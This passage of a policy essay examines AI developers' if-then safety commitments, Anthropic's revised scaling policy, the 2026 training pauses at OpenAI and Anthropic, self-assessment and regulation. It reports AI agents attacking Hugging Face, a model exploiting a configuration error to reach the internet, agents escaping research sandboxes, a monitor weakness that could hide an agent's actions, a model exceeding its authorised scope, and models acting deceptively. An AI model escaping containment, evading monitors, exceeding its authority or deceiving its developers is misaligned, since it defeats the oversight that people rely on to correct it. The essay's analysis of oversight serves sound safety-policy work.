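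One of Anthropic's reasons was that ambiguous test results had not persuaded other companies or governments to act, and the US government was prioritizing growth. It also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone, citing a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Finally, it argued that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

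The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that reach its threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead first.
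- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained that risk. It will then delay until its own measures are at least as good.

Neither promise covers cases where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but this postpones the decision, which an if-then commitment was supposed to avoid.

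Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promises anyway, and that breaking them would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Both can be right, since the earlier policy did allow revisions, but others have little reason to hold back in return for a commitment that a company can revise when it becomes hard to keep.

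### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller runs continued so that researchers could study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards, which a complete halt would have prevented.

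OpenAI began a second pause in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that some reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found and resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause.

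It found no easy way for the agents to escape and also hide from its monitors. But in a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

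OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. AISI has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision did not stop the development of stronger models.

In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and not to any incident. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It used some of the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

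Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This would make a 60-day development cycle about 25% longer, but if AI shortened development to a week, the same wait would triple the cycle. The rule therefore slows development most, proportionally, when self-improvement is fastest. However short development becomes, the wait allows at most 26 generations a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, which would allow at most four to six.

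OpenAI's August pause was partly a response to a capability threshold. Its September pause followed an incident, and Anthropic's pause followed a decision by its leaders. The developers were therefore willing to pause despite the drawbacks, but their published thresholds don't explain most of the pauses.

### When a threshold is hard to recognise

Earlier in November, Anthropic had announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to progress twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explains a large part of the increase. Two years' progress would then take one year, so if progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, it would instead multiply it by 81.

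The evidence had put Anthropic very close to that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not. After METR's later investigation, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

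Anthropic based its announcement on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The lead-time argument applies here too, because the company admitted that it had noticed past significant acceleration only after it happened. A rule triggered by observed results would therefore probably take effect late. But outsiders haven't seen the forecast and can't check it, and Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or when it expected them.

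An if-then commitment can fail because nobody knows whether its condition has been met, but in this case the required response was also unclear. Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold itself, and that the company was still evaluating the implications of the announcement. The policy's plans for this point include ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development and outside review of risk reports, but no automatic pause.

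### Moving the threshold

Anthropic revised the same threshold in July 2026, four months before announcing that the company had met it. Under the new wording, AI could speed up research dramatically without meeting the threshold if other factors slowed progress by as much. The change is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to meet.

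The changelog shows that Anthropic had loosened its rules before. In October 2024, it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt into a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and preparation. In May 2025, the month it introduced ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Over the years, it also tightened the rules by adding thresholds and outside review.

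*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes holding developers to the commitments people would have written in 2020. Such a commitment might have required a pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both, and the post concludes that companies should pause. This is a useful check on shifting standards, but people in 2020 might have chosen those warning signs because they expected only very dangerous systems to show them. If weak models show them too, the signs are less informative than people thought, and changing the threshold can be justified.

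A regulator can let thresholds change in response to new evidence without letting developers loosen each one as they reach it. It could require developers to publish the new evidence for any change, get approval from someone who would not profit from the change, and apply the old threshold to any model already in testing.

### Companies judging themselves

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are also dangerous. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers models past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one.

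A developer that assesses its own model can defeat a good stopping rule, without lying about any result, by reporting only the favorable ones. Suppose it runs the 70/20 test ten times and reports only five clean results. A dangerous model has a 15% chance of producing at least five clean results in ten tests, compared with a less than 1% chance of being cleared under Wald's rule. A regulator could prevent this by having developers register each test in advance and report every result.

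Outside evaluators help only as far as they can publish what they find, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Pauses are even harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run or will see the run begin. The blog concedes that something probably did move, since Anthropic also reported a delay to investors in a filing where false statements carry legal risk. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

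Companies that assess themselves don't always reach the conclusion that suits them. Nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met. But the declaration didn't require a pause, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if declaring a threshold met had severe consequences.

### Rivals and the law

A company's promise does not bind its competitors, so only an agreement or a law can make the threshold apply to everyone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that Meta kept accelerating when OpenAI slowed down in August. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites the same problem as part of the reason Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

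The EU's AI Act comes closest to tying restrictions to evidence in advance. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and developers of such models must test them and reduce the risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models itself and asking developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

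The Act's computing threshold only determines who has the extra duties, and the Commission decides case by case whether the evidence justifies more. The Act doesn't tie particular test results to particular restrictions. This lets the Commission respond to hazards nobody foresaw, but developers can't be sure in advance what evidence would stop a release.

The audits that Illinois's law requires can show whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which partly addresses the complaint about self-assessment. They can't make up for a weak framework, and unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad result, someone still has to decide what to do. Mowshowitz has a related worry about Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk reports and testing. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

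Under Amodei's plan, the law would also block the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That would turn the if-then commitment into a rule for all American developers. Whoever wrote the rule would still have to choose a default for models in the zone of ambiguity, which might have crossed a threshold.

### How a restriction ends

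Wald's rule has one boundary for restricting a model and another for clearing it. Many proposed restrictions have no boundary for clearing. Anthropic will resume training when it is satisfied, and OpenAI decided for itself that its repairs were good enough. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that it could not build AI safely, but he names no result that would lead to that conclusion, so his promise lacks a boundary for restricting.

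Legislators can use an expiry clause, which ends a restriction on a set date unless officials renew it, or a review clause, which keeps it in force until officials reconsider and lift it. The difference matters when officials are slow. Suppose a regulator with a prior of 8% has just received the result of a perfect test, but officials have only a 50% chance of acting on it in each period. The table shows the expected loss over three periods, assuming one renewal is enough to keep the restriction in place.

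| Can officials withdraw a system after release? | Expiry clause | Review clause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| No | 10.8 | 8.1 |

If officials don't act, an expiry clause sometimes allows the release of a dangerous system, while a review clause keeps some safe systems off the market. Expiry is better if officials can still correct a mistaken release; otherwise, review is better. A law could therefore let limits on closed models expire but keep limits on publishing a model's parameters until officials lift them.

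Neither clause defines what evidence should persuade the officials, so the law also needs a standard that a safe model could meet to have the restriction lifted. Because of the blind spot described above, a requirement of 80 to 1 would become a permanent ban unless someone developed a new kind of test.
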